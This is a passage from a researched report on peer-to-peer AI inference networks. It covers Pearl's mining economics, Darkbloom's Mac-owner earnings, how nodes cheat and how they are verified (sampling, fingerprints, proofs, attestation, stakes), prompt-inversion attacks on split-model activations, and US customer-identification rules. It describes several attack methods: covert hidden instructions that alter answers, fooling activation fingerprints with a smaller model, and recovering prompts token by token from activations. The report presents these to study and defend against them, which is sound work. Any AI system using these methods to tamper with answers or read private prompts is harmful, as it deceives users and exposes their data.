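Customer spending isn't in the formula, so a network can pay out far more than it earns. Suppose a subnet issues 2,000 tokens a day, priced at $10 each. The operators receive $8,200 of that $20,000, even if customers spent only $1,000. The other $7,200 comes from people who buy the operators' tokens, perhaps because they expect the network to grow. Existing holders also bear part of the cost, since each new token reduces their share of the total.

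The arrangement can pay for GPUs before there are enough customers to keep them busy, but it also makes operators dependent on the token market. If the token price in the example fell to $5, operators would receive $4,100, and those with costs of $7,000 would start to leave even though customers were spending as much as before. A low price on a token-funded network also isn't good evidence that it runs models cheaply, because token buyers may be covering most of the cost.

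### Pearl's 112 megawatts

The blockchain Pearl paid a very large number of GPU owners, although it had hardly any customers. It is a mining network, but its promoters presented the mining as AI work. Pearl's miners multiply matrices (large tables of numbers), which is also most of the work in running a language model, whereas Bitcoin miners repeat a calculation that has no other use. In principle, a GPU could answer a customer's question and mine coins with the same calculation. Pearl calls this proof of useful work.

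*Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026) dates the network's launch to April 27, 2026. On May 15, the cloud company Together AI announced an exclusive partnership and offered a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 at more than 25% off, with future coins covering the discount. It said that GPUs doing AI work could produce the coin "at no additional cost" (Together AI, 2026). Miners rushed to join, and the coin reached about $1.65 on May 29. Tom's Hardware cited a profitability tracker that had estimated an RTX 5090 could make roughly $33.80 a day. Within weeks, according to Philpot, the tracker's estimate had fallen to $17.19, because the network divides a fixed supply of new coins among however many miners join.

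In June, Uko (2026) reported in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* on a study that found no useful AI output from the mining. The researchers estimated the number of cards by dividing the network's total mining speed, 24 exahashes per second, by that of one RTX 3090, about 75 terahashes per second. The resulting 320,000 cards would draw 112 megawatts at their rated power of 350 watts each.

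The figure of 320,000 cards is an equivalent, not a count. If many miners used newer GPUs that do more work per watt, both the number of cards and the real power use would be lower. Many of the machines weren't in homes. Philpot describes miners renting RTX 4090s and 5090s on marketplaces, and an official pool that accepts only H100 and H200 datacenter cards.

As evidence for the claim about useful output, the researchers report that all 8,012 mining machines they examined had hardware capable of inference. They also searched the most popular mining program for text that inference software would normally contain, such as the names of models or serving tools, and found none. They acknowledge that this search is suggestive rather than conclusive.

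In the third, more direct test, the researchers wrote their own miner, which multiplied random matrices and ran no model. A mining pool, which combines many miners' work and divides the reward, accepted 44 of its results, three from an RTX 3090 and 41 from an AMD MI300X. The researchers also measured the miner's speed on an ordinary processor and an Apple chip, but neither produced an accepted result.

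Miners can win on Pearl with random numbers because the software puts each small block of the result through a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random whatever the input. A block wins if its hash falls below a target, so a block from a real language model has the same chance as one from random numbers. Running a real model takes extra memory and software and earns a miner nothing more unless a customer pays. The researchers also tried a statistical check that could tell random matrices from a model's, but a miner can pass it by drawing the random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution.

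Lord of Pearls' *AI Compute Onchain* (2026), from a site that promotes the coin, contradicts this conclusion. It describes miners as running real inference for customers, with software that includes a modified version of the model server vLLM. This could be true of Pearl's official software even if most miners use a different program that has no model server. The study's evidence is strong for the program it examined but weaker for the whole network, so "zero" is a slight overstatement.

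Philpot, who works for the mining company Luxor, thinks the mechanism is sound but largely agrees about the result, describing most of the mining as inference that nobody bought. He says Together AI's service shows that the mechanism can mine coins from inference someone has paid for. The researchers are more sceptical of the service and call it a financial subsidy, because Together AI answers customers on its own GPUs and the miners they studied take no part. Either way, one discounted model would have used only a tiny part of the network's claimed capacity.

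An RTX 3090 earned 19.8 cents per hour when the coin was worth 76 cents, according to the study. For 320,000 such cards, that is about $1.5 million a day, almost all of which came from people buying the coin.

The researchers also argue that Pearl took GPUs away from real work. On Vast.ai, the share of budget cards in use rose from 57% to 94%, and their average rental price rose by 38%. The median price of an RTX 3090 had been about 15 cents an hour for six months. It nearly doubled, to 27.6 cents, in the two weeks after the popular mining program came out on May 15. One miner said in a video that he had moved five RTX 5090s from an AI inference service to Pearl.

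The timing makes a connection likely, but the new program and Together AI's announcement came on the same day, so their effects can't be separated by timing alone. The study also attributes an earlier, slower rise in use to Pearl's launch, which it places in March. If Philpot's date of April 27 is right, part of that rise came before the launch and needs another explanation.

For peer-to-peer inference, the episode shows that money can bring together a great many GPUs within weeks. The owners and renters did the work the protocol paid for, which did not include producing answers.

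### Darkbloom without a token

Darkbloom's customers pay in dollars, and there is no token for investors to buy. Bankless, a crypto publication, says this sets it apart from most networks of its kind, because providers earn money only from real demand. Eigen Labs now also pays providers a subsidy, so their earnings no longer come entirely from demand, but the subsidy is small enough that demand still matters.

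Darkbloom's business idea is that Mac owners have already paid for their machines, so the main cost of running a model on one is electricity. *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* contrasts this with the usual chain of chip maker, cloud company and API provider, each of which adds a margin. Darkbloom aims for prices about 50% below those of typical providers. According to the same page, Apple has sold more than 100 million suitable machines since 2020, and the average one sits idle for 18 hours a day.

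Darkbloom charges no platform fee during its public test phase, so owners keep all the revenue from the requests they serve. They can charge less than the platform's price but not more. They can also host software-testing jobs, for which they keep 90% of the revenue.

The subsidy is a monthly base reward for staying online. Darkbloom's *Earnings Calculator* lists $10 a month for a Mac with 24 GB of memory, $26 for one with 128 GB and $40 for one with 512 GB. To qualify, a machine has to be online at least 90% of the time. *Explained simply*, an unsigned guide based on Darkbloom's code, puts the fund for these rewards at about $9,000 a month. That would pay the full reward to about 350 Macs with 128 GB or 900 with 24 GB, though other Macs could be online without receiving it.

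Owners' earnings from requests depend mostly on how often their machines have work. Darkbloom estimates that a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB could make $204.89 a month. This assumes the Mac spends 60% of its time generating tokens with Qwen3.6 35B, at 75 cents per million tokens. The implied speed is about 175 tokens per second, which is plausible for a model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

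The estimate for another model is harder to explain. The page gives $144.15 a month for GPT-OSS 20B, whose output sells for 7 cents per million tokens. To earn that much from output alone, the same Mac would need to generate about 1,300 tokens per second. The calculator may include income from prompts, or from several requests processed together, but an earlier version of it assumed one request at a time.

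The 60% is also optimistic. The earlier version assumed 5% because owners of identical Macs were earning very different amounts. At 5%, the $204.89 falls to about $17. Supply seems to have grown faster than demand. MindStudio, a software company, says Darkbloom raised its minimum memory to 48 GB because of high demand, apparently from owners who wanted to join. Bankless also concluded that owners were receiving too little revenue to make joining worthwhile.

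In late October 2026, Darkbloom warned owners to expect to earn less. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*, which draws on a report in The Register, gives the reduced earnings as $1.23 a day. This must be for one machine, because base rewards alone total about $300 a day across the network. It comes to $37 over 30 days, the same amount MindStudio says the calculator showed for a Mac Studio with 96 GB. If both figures come from the calculator, the $1.23 is a projection and actual earnings could differ. It also can't be compared directly with the $204.89, which assumes a different Mac and a very busy network.

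The warning came after prices fell elsewhere. According to The Register's figures, the price of a million Anthropic tokens fell 77%, from $2.65 in May to 62 cents in October. Darkbloom doesn't run Anthropic's models, but its customers can choose between a cheap small model and a better one that has become less expensive. The 62 cents is probably an average over prompts and answers. For a customer who sends nine prompt tokens for each output token, Qwen on Darkbloom averages about 15 cents per million. Darkbloom was still cheaper, but using it saved customers much less.

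Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, blamed the fall on datacenters. He said a cluster of Nvidia GPUs produced about 20 times as much as at the start of the year, and that operators could cut prices by 90% and still keep half of what they charged as profit. "The market caught up to our price," he said. His figures are consistent if datacenters had been selling roughly at cost. Getting 20 times the output from the same cluster would reduce the cost per token to about 5% of the old price, so a price cut to 10% would be about half cost and half profit. But Kydo speaks for a competitor, and his figures don't come from any datacenter's accounts.

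The explanation is still reasonable, because datacenters gain from new chips and better software and have enough users to fill large batches. A Mac bought in 2024 stays about as fast as when it was new, and it seldom has many requests to batch. Speed also began to matter more for winning customers. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenRouter, which passes requests to competing hosts, had started to favour speed over low cost.

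### One owner's daily balance

Electricity is a small expense for a Mac owner. Suppose the M4 Max uses 100 watts while generating and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US households pay. At 175 tokens per second, a million tokens take about an hour and a half and use 2.7 cents of electricity. The owner sells those tokens for 75 cents when running Qwen, but only 7 cents when running GPT-OSS.

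The Mac would have to generate 1.64 million output tokens with Qwen to earn $1.23, which would take 2.6 hours. It would sit idle for the other 21.4 hours of the day. It would use 0.47 kilowatt-hours of electricity over the day, which would cost 8 cents, so the owner would keep $1.15.

The table compares this with other ways to use a Mac or a gaming card. The mining and rental rows are based on the Pearl study's figures for an RTX 3090. They include only the card's 350 watts, so the rest of the computer would add to the electricity bill.

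| Machine and work | Income per day | Electricity | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Max on Darkbloom, busy 60% of the time | $6.74 | $0.26 | $6.48 |
| M4 Max earning the October figure | $1.23 | $0.08 | $1.15 |
| M4 Max online with no requests, base reward only | $0.85 | $0.04 | $0.81 |
| RTX 3090 mining Pearl, coin at 76 cents | $4.75 | $1.43 | $3.32 |
| RTX 3090 mining Pearl, coin at 21 cents | $1.32 | $1.43 | −$0.11 |
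| RTX 3090 rented out at 20 cents an hour, 97% of the time | $4.66 | $1.39 | $3.27, before marketplace fees |

At $1.15 a day, someone who already owns the Mac makes about $420 a year. Someone who bought a $4,000 machine to run Darkbloom would need nine and a half years to earn back the price, assuming token prices stopped falling. Darkbloom therefore makes more sense as a use for spare machines than as a reason to buy new ones. A Mac with no requests would still bring in 81 cents a day after electricity, so at October's level much of an owner's income could come from Eigen Labs instead of customers.

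The gaming card's owner would have earned almost the same from mining as from renting the card out, as long as the coin stayed near 76 cents. Switching takes little more than installing another program, so a network that depends on these owners has to keep matching the best offer, which in the spring of 2026 came from mining.

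## Whether nodes can cheat or read the prompts

A GPU owner paid per token can keep more of the money by doing less work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common shortcuts: running a smaller model, compressing the weights more than advertised, skipping layers, ignoring the early part of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. An owner can also change the answers on purpose. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden instructions that made a model advertise a vitamin supplement or avoid talking about poverty.

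A node can return a bad answer without its owner committing fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies hosting Moonshot's Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's. It also cites a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks. A check can show that a node isn't running the model correctly, but not whether the owner intended it.

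In a split-model network, one bad node can spoil an answer. If 5% of nodes are dishonest and the client picks ten at random, the chain has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. In a whole-model network, the chance is 5%.

### Why honest answers differ

Running the same request on a trusted machine and comparing the answers doesn't reliably expose a cheating node, because two honest machines often give different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different GPU types add numbers in different orders, and the same GPU may change the order when it processes more requests at once.

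These differences are tiny, but they can decide which token comes next when two are almost equally likely. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size flipped 0.32% to 0.59% of tokens on two small Llama models. At a flip rate of 0.5% per token, only about 8% of 500-token answers would be identical to the end. After the first flip, the two texts continue from different words and may have little in common.

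One solution is to remove the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a network in which checkers repeat a disputed request and compare the output byte by byte. Karvonen and colleagues note that exact comparison works if the model, software and type of GPU are fixed. This is hard to arrange on a network of people's own machines, so most checks have to allow for some rounding differences.

### Repeating a sample of requests

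Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, compares answers one token at a time. The node and the checker use the same random seed, a number that determines every random choice during generation. The checker runs the prompt and the node's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. At each position, the checker works out which token the model would have picked given the node's earlier tokens, so one differing token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

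In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched the expected ones. When a token differs, the checker measures how far it scored below the expected token. Rounding causes only small gaps, while a different model causes larger ones, and the checker averages the gaps over many tokens. The method detected 4-bit compression within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the compressed model would look more suspicious than one from an honest node over 99.9% of the time.

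Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. When the researchers allowed honest nodes to use either A100 or H200 GPUs, they had trouble telling whether a node running Qwen3-30B-A3B had raised the temperature, a setting for randomness, from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection was much better when the node and the checker both used H200s.

Checking adds no work for the node. The checker can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as generating it, so checking 1% of requests adds only 0.2% to 0.3% to the network's computation. But the checker needs the prompt, the seed and the whole model, which for Kimi K3 means 1.56 TB of weights.

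A split-model network could check one stage at a time by having another node with the same layers repeat the calculation from the same input. This requires a reliable record of what each node received and sent, or operators could blame each other's nodes for a mismatch. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a design in which nodes sign their activations, so a mismatch can be traced to the node responsible.

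### Fingerprints of activations

A node can also send evidence with its answer. Every 32 tokens, a TOPLOC node takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer of activations and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest numbers because they are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. A checker then runs the finished text through the model and compares the fingerprints.

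Ong and colleagues tested the method on A100s and RTX 4090s with several versions of the attention software. They rejected a fingerprint if more than 38 of its 128 numbers had the wrong exponent (rough size), or if the finer digits were too far off. Honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while runs with hidden instructions had at least 67 and runs with a different model had at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests. It added only 0.26 ms per token for the node, and checking took 81 ms.

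It is less reliable at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculation, which might disappear if the node and the checker used different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and used 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods.

A more serious weakness of all such fingerprints is that an owner can have a small model write the answer, then run the text through the large model once to produce a valid fingerprint. That pass takes a third to a fifth as much work as generating the text, so the owner still saves most of the work. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Token-DiFR avoids this weakness because the seed determines which tokens the large model would have chosen.

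### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a client check a node's calculation without repeating it or trusting the node. A zero-knowledge proof also hides private data used in the calculation, such as secret weights. Hiding the weights matters less for open-weight models, since their weights are already public.

These proofs used to be too slow for practical use. Ong and colleagues cited a system, zkLLM, that took 986 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 23 days for 2,000 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one workstation GPU. Most of the apparent gain comes from proving all the tokens together. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM.

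By Solberg's analysis, a false proof has about a one in 10³¹ chance of passing, but producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents. Darkbloom would charge about 0.3 cents for 4,096 output tokens from a Qwen model of similar size, so the proof would cost about 20 times as much as the answer. The proof is also 135 MiB, takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, and isn't zero-knowledge.

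Sable avoids the rounding problem by requiring the node to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A different token doesn't necessarily make the answer worse, and for two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics tests.

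Anthropic's FlashProve handles a larger model, the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, and its proofs are zero-knowledge. The paper *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) gives 58.8 seconds as the time to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt on an H100. Solberg's figures for large batches work out at about nine seconds per prompt. FlashProve needs about 260 GB of ordinary memory and Sable needs up to 188 GB, which rules out most home computers.

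Proving only part of the work takes less computation than proving all of it. If a fraction σ of the calculation is wrong and the verifier checks k random pieces, the chance of finding an error is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Checking ten pieces gives a 99.9% chance if half the work is wrong, but only 65% if a tenth is wrong. Song's FlashProve-Next uses this kind of sampling and works with ordinary rounding, but at its default setting a provider could skip almost half the calculation and still pass. FlashProve-Next also took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

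*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter method. The node runs the model as usual and publishes a short hash that fixes all the intermediate results, so the node's owner can't change them later. The node then reveals the values along a path through the model for the client to check. For Llama 2 7B, creating the hash took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The client receives about 3.4 MB and checks it in 12 milliseconds. Because the client sees only a small part of the calculation, this method is better at catching widespread cheating than a single altered number.

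In Merbaum and colleagues' system, the client checks the answer as it arrives. The server sends the results of the model's matrix multiplications, and the client does the smaller calculations in between. An error-correcting code, applied to the weights before any requests, spreads the effect of a wrong result over many positions, so the client can catch an error by checking a few positions at random. The server does almost no extra work. In a test, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4. But the system needs a lot of bandwidth. The test used a 1 Gbit/s connection, 50 times as fast as a 20 Mbit/s home upload.

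### Trusted hardware

In attestation, a protected part of the node's chip computes a hash of the software at startup and signs it with a key that the node's owner can't extract. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then sends the request only if the hash matches software on an approved list.

Using trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a chip that keep data from the machine's owner, can be much faster than generating a proof. Cunningham puts the slowdown at two to three times. This method has no detection rate comparable to Token-DiFR's, because a machine either has a valid signature or doesn't. Its security depends on how hard it is to steal the signing key or interfere with approved software while it runs.

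Song objects that this moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and limits a network to certain chips. Physical access is also a problem, because a possible attacker in a peer-to-peer network has the computer at home, while a datacenter can keep strangers away from its servers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's paper on the H100's protected mode excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks".

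### When cheating does not pay

A network doesn't have to check every request if nodes lose enough when they fail a check. Suppose a node earns a fee F per request, can save G by cheating, and has put down a deposit S, called a stake. The network checks each request with probability p, and a node that fails a check forfeits both the fee and the stake.

A cheating node always gains G and loses S + F with probability p. Its average gain from cheating is therefore

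G − p × (S + F)

Cheating doesn't pay if this is negative, so the network needs

p > G / (S + F)

Suppose a node earns a fee of 1 per request, saves 0.6 by cheating, and loses both the fee and a stake of 50 if a check catches it. Checking one request in 85 (0.6 / 51, or about 1.2%) is then just enough to remove the expected gain from cheating.

| Stake, in fees | Share of requests to check |
|---|---|
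| 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.12% |

Repeating 1.2% of requests adds only about 1.2% to the network's computation. Requiring a Sable proof for the same share of requests would add 60%, because a proof takes about 50 times as much computation as inference.

The calculation assumes perfect checks. If a check catches cheating with probability d and wrongly fails an honest node with probability e, the condition becomes p × (d − e) × (S + F) > G. With d at 95% and e at 1%, the network has to check 1.25% of requests, only slightly more than with perfect checks. But if it required identical text from different kinds of GPU, and 92% of honest 500-token answers failed, an honest node would lose more than half a fee per request on average. To keep honest owners, the checks therefore have to tolerate rounding differences.

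*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that taking only part of a node's stake also weakens later penalties. In its model, a node that fails a check keeps its fee and loses a fixed share of its remaining stake. If that share is 20%, the first penalty on a stake of 50 is 10, so the network has to check 6% of requests to cancel out a saving of 0.6 per request from cheating. After one penalty, the stake is 40 and the next penalty is only 8. At the same checking rate, the expected loss per request falls to 0.48, which is less than the saving, so cheating becomes profitable.

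The condition for a single request is p × a × S ≥ G, where a is the share of the stake taken. For a node that stays on the network, Shang and colleagues derive a stricter one:

p × a × S ≥ G × (1 + δ × p × a / (1 − δ))

Here δ measures how much the next round is worth to the node, which depends mainly on the probability that the node will still be on the network. With checks on 1% of requests, a 20% penalty and δ at 0.95, the stake has to be 3.8% larger than under the simple condition. A node that always cheated would earn an estimated 1.5% to 8.2% more than an honest one on three existing designs, including those in *EigenAI* and *VeriLLM*.

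The gap may be larger than that. Shang and colleagues use values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98, but they also estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. With those values, the stake in the same example would have to be 13% to 40% larger. Taking the whole stake after one failure closes the gap, but an honest owner who is failed by mistake then loses much more.

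### Collusion and new identities

Checks are less useful if the checkers collude with the cheater. If half of them always approve a node's work, the network has to check 2.4% of requests instead of 1.2%. Committees can fail more abruptly. In *EigenAI*'s design, a committee needs a majority of, for example, two thirds to settle a disputed result, so a group with more than a third of the votes can block a penalty. The checkers also have to repeat the request inside attested hardware, which makes it harder for them to invent a result.

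*VeriLLM* describes two other safeguards. Nodes commit to their results before the network randomly chooses which parts to check, so they can't prepare correct results for only those parts. A single honest checker can overrule a dishonest group by submitting a zero-knowledge proof of the error. The computation this proof requires matters less here, since the proof is needed only in a dispute.

New identities are a greater problem for networks without deposits. An owner who loses a good reputation can return under another name, so the only real loss is the fee for one request. In the example, the network would have to check 60% of requests. A deposit of 50 for each new identity brings this back to 1.2%. Someone with many identities might also get to check their own work. If the network selects checkers by stake, splitting a deposit among several names gives no advantage. If the deposit is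 in the network's own token and the token's price halves, the required rate of checks nearly doubles.

Free volunteer networks such as Petals have no fee or deposit to take from a node that cheats. Their volunteers don't earn anything by cheating, but someone might still want to alter answers, for example to insert a security flaw into a program. The risk of losing a deposit can deter owners who cheat to save money, but it doesn't work against this kind of sabotage. If the sabotage were worth 1,000 fees to the attacker and the flawed program reached the user before it was caught, losing a deposit of 50 fees wouldn't be a deterrent, even if every request were checked.

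### Why activations are not encryption

The owner of a whole-model node receives the prompt as text unless something prevents it. The owner of a split-model node receives activations, which look like meaningless numbers but are not encrypted. They are computed without a secret key, by running the prompt through layers whose weights anyone can download.

An attacker can therefore guess a prompt, run it through the same layers and compare the result with the activations it received. It can guess one token at a time, because in these models each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one that matches best, then moves on to the second.

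Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, argue that trying every token in the vocabulary at each position would recover the prompt perfectly but take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt needs 3.2 million trials. Their attack first adjusts a set of input vectors until they produce roughly the right activations. For each vector, it then tests only the ten nearest tokens and ten more that a small language model predicts, which takes at most 2,000 trials for the whole prompt.

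In Petals, the first node's owner can read the prompt without this attack, because the client sends that node the prompt's token vectors, which the owner can look up in the public embeddings table. The last node's owner can use the public weights to work out the likely next token. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) presents an attack that uses the activations at both ends of the chain to reconstruct the prompt and the answer together.

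### How much attackers recovered

Qu and colleagues divided Llama-65B, which has 80 layers, among three to five participants. One of them followed the rules but recorded the activations it received and tried to reconstruct the prompt from them. With four participants, this attack recovered 92% of the tokens in airline reviews from activations after 20 layers, and 88.4% after 60. The best earlier method recovered 22.8% after 60 layers. Names and other key terms were harder to recover because they often consist of several tokens, but the attack recovered 66% of them completely.

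Later experiments used smaller models. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on three kinds of text. Cunningham trained a simple program to guess tokens from the activations of Mistral 7B.

| Model | Layers before the attacker | Text | Tokens recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-65B | 20 | Airline reviews | 92.0% | Qu and colleagues |
| Llama-65B | 40 | Airline reviews | 90.5% | Qu and colleagues |
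| Llama-65B | 60 | Airline reviews | 88.4% | Qu and colleagues |
| Guanaco-65B, with some weights hidden from the attacker | 60 | Airline reviews | 85.4% | Qu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 6 | Wikipedia text | 63.3% | *LLM-Attack Suite* |
| GPT-2 | 6 | Computer code | 64.9% | *LLM-Attack Suite* |
| GPT-2 | 6 | Artificial clinical notes | 100% | *LLM-Attack Suite* |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | Mixed | 58.8% | Cunningham |
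| Mistral 7B | 8 | Mixed | 34.8% | Cunningham |

The attacks were different, so the lower figures don't mean that smaller models are safer. Cunningham's program was trained on only about 880 examples and predicted each token without using the surrounding words. Cunningham calls the results a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. The perfect score on clinical notes is a special case, because the notes followed templates.

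Qu and colleagues' attack adjusts the vectors 2,000 times, and an attacker whose node comes after layer 60 has to run three quarters of the model to do it. A volunteer with one gaming card couldn't easily read every prompt that came through, but could save the activations and process them later on a larger rented machine. The researchers simulated the attack rather than trying it on a public network. They told the developers of Petals about it 60 days before publication and recommended warning users not to put sensitive information in their prompts.

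### Keeping the first layers at home

Cunningham's defense is to run the first and last layers on the user's own computer. Each extra layer takes about 3 ms per token on an RTX 3090, which is little compared with the network delay. Keeping five layers at each end would reduce the speed by an estimated 10% to 15%.

In Cunningham's test, running the first eight layers on the user's own computer, instead of the first two, cut the share of tokens the attacker recovered from 58.8% to 34.8%. But this defense depends on the attacker not having the weights of those layers, and anyone can download the weights of an unmodified open-weight model. Cunningham therefore suggests retraining the local layers to make them private.

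Qu and colleagues' results cast doubt on both parts of this defense. At 4 bits, the first 20 layers of Llama-65B take up about 8 GB and the first 60 about 24 GB. Even if a user filled a gaming card with local layers, the stronger attack could still recover 88% of the prompt's tokens. On Guanaco-65B, a retrained version of the model, the attacker recovered 85.4% without knowing the changes to the earlier layers. Those changes were small additions to a public model, so more extensive retraining might protect the prompt better.

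Adding random noise to the activations doesn't help much either. A small amount left recovery at 87.7%, and a larger amount reduced it only to 79.5% while seriously damaging the model's output. Rounding activations to 8 bits, as Petals does to save bandwidth, also left recovery high. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it sharply but ruined the output. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) found that some layers leak more than others and that carefully directed noise protects better than random noise.

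### Hiding the prompt with mathematics

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. It gives strong privacy, but according to Cunningham it makes computation 100 to 1,000 times slower.

Merbaum and colleagues' system has a faster privacy mode. The client adds a random-looking mask to the numbers before each matrix multiplication and removes its effect from the result. The server does no extra work, but each multiplication needs a round trip. With 64 layers and a 100 ms round trip, even one trip per layer would add 6.4 seconds per token. The researchers recommend this mode only for fast connections, such as those inside a datacenter.

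*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the work between two servers so that neither learns the prompt and the client can check the answer. For Llama 2 70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of the model's 140 GB, and the servers do no more work than in ordinary inference. However, the two servers must not share information. On a network where anyone can create several identities, a user can't easily tell whether two nodes have different owners.

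### Darkbloom's sealed Macs

Darkbloom tries to prevent the Mac's owner from reading users' prompts. The user's app encrypts the prompt before sending it, and only a key tied to the selected Mac can decrypt it. Apple's security hardware creates the key, and a chain of certificates links the key to Apple. While the model is running, macOS blocks debugging tools and keeps other programs from reading the model's memory.

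This avoids the delays of split inference and masking. The main drawback is that the network can use only Apple computers, and the model has to fit on one of them.

Users must also trust Apple's hardware and operating system, as well as Darkbloom's software and coordinator. The coordinator checks Apple's certificates but publishes only the result, to avoid identifying individual Macs, so users can't inspect the full evidence. Darkbloom says it removes the "software paths" to the data, but that claim doesn't cover physical tampering with the hardware. The guarantee covers only requests sent directly to Darkbloom. Another service that forwards a request may be able to read it.

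Privacy makes answers harder to check, because a checker needs the prompt to rerun a request. The checker can rerun the request inside another sealed machine, or pose as a customer and send its own prompts, as Karvonen and colleagues did with commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Posing as a customer doesn't expose anyone else's prompt, but it works only if the node can't recognize the test.

### What hidden prompts mean for oversight

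Hiding prompts from a node's owner protects a patient asking about an illness, but it also prevents the owner from noticing when someone uses the model to plan a crime or write malware. The owner of an ordinary node that runs the whole model could read a suspicious request and refuse it, although few owners would want to look through strangers' conversations.

Split-model networks protect poorly against nodes that cheat or read prompts. Someone determined to snoop can recover much of a prompt, but a typical volunteer sees only numbers and won't notice misuse. A volunteer could recover prompts to look for dangerous requests, but that would mean spying on every user.

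Darkbloom encrypts prompts so that its coordinator can't read them either. Eigen Labs can still see which account sent a request, how many tokens it used and when. It could close an account after a complaint or unusual usage, but it can't routinely screen prompts as a cloud company can when it receives them as text.

A safety filter inside the sealed software could check prompts for dangerous requests without showing them to the Mac's owner, and attestation could confirm that the node was running the filter. If the filter only refused dangerous requests, the prompts would stay private, but nobody would learn who had sent the dangerous ones. If it reported users to Eigen Labs, the company could investigate, but customers would lose the privacy they were promised.

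## What the law asks of cloud providers, and where peer networks fall

As of December 2026, no US rule requires cloud companies in general to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but has not finalized it. A narrower export rule, in effect since November 2026, covers large data centers outside the United States that serve companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A volunteer network that answers individuals' questions falls outside both rules, but so does much ordinary cloud business.

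### The customer checks proposed in 2024

Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes two main duties under a proposed rule for US companies that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing on which customers run their own software. These companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model. The Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions and restrict customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

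Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that the first duty would require providers to verify foreign persons who open or maintain an account. This duty would apply regardless of what the customer runs. If a student in Nairobi rented one GPU for an hour to try out a chatbot, the provider would have to identify that student. For a student in Ohio, it would only have to establish that the customer was not foreign. The first duty would therefore cover ordinary inference by foreign customers on rented machines, while the second would cover only training.

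When Commerce announced the proposal, its Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have similar KYC requirements. The hosting industry objected to the details. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition argues that the key terms lack coherent definitions and that the scope is too broad. It also asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about the AI models they train. Providers would then not have to inspect customers' work, but the reliability of the training reports would depend on customers giving accurate information.

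The identification requirement comes from a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of US cloud services. The requirement to report training came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identification requirement. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed in text collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it since.

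### Export controls on rented chips

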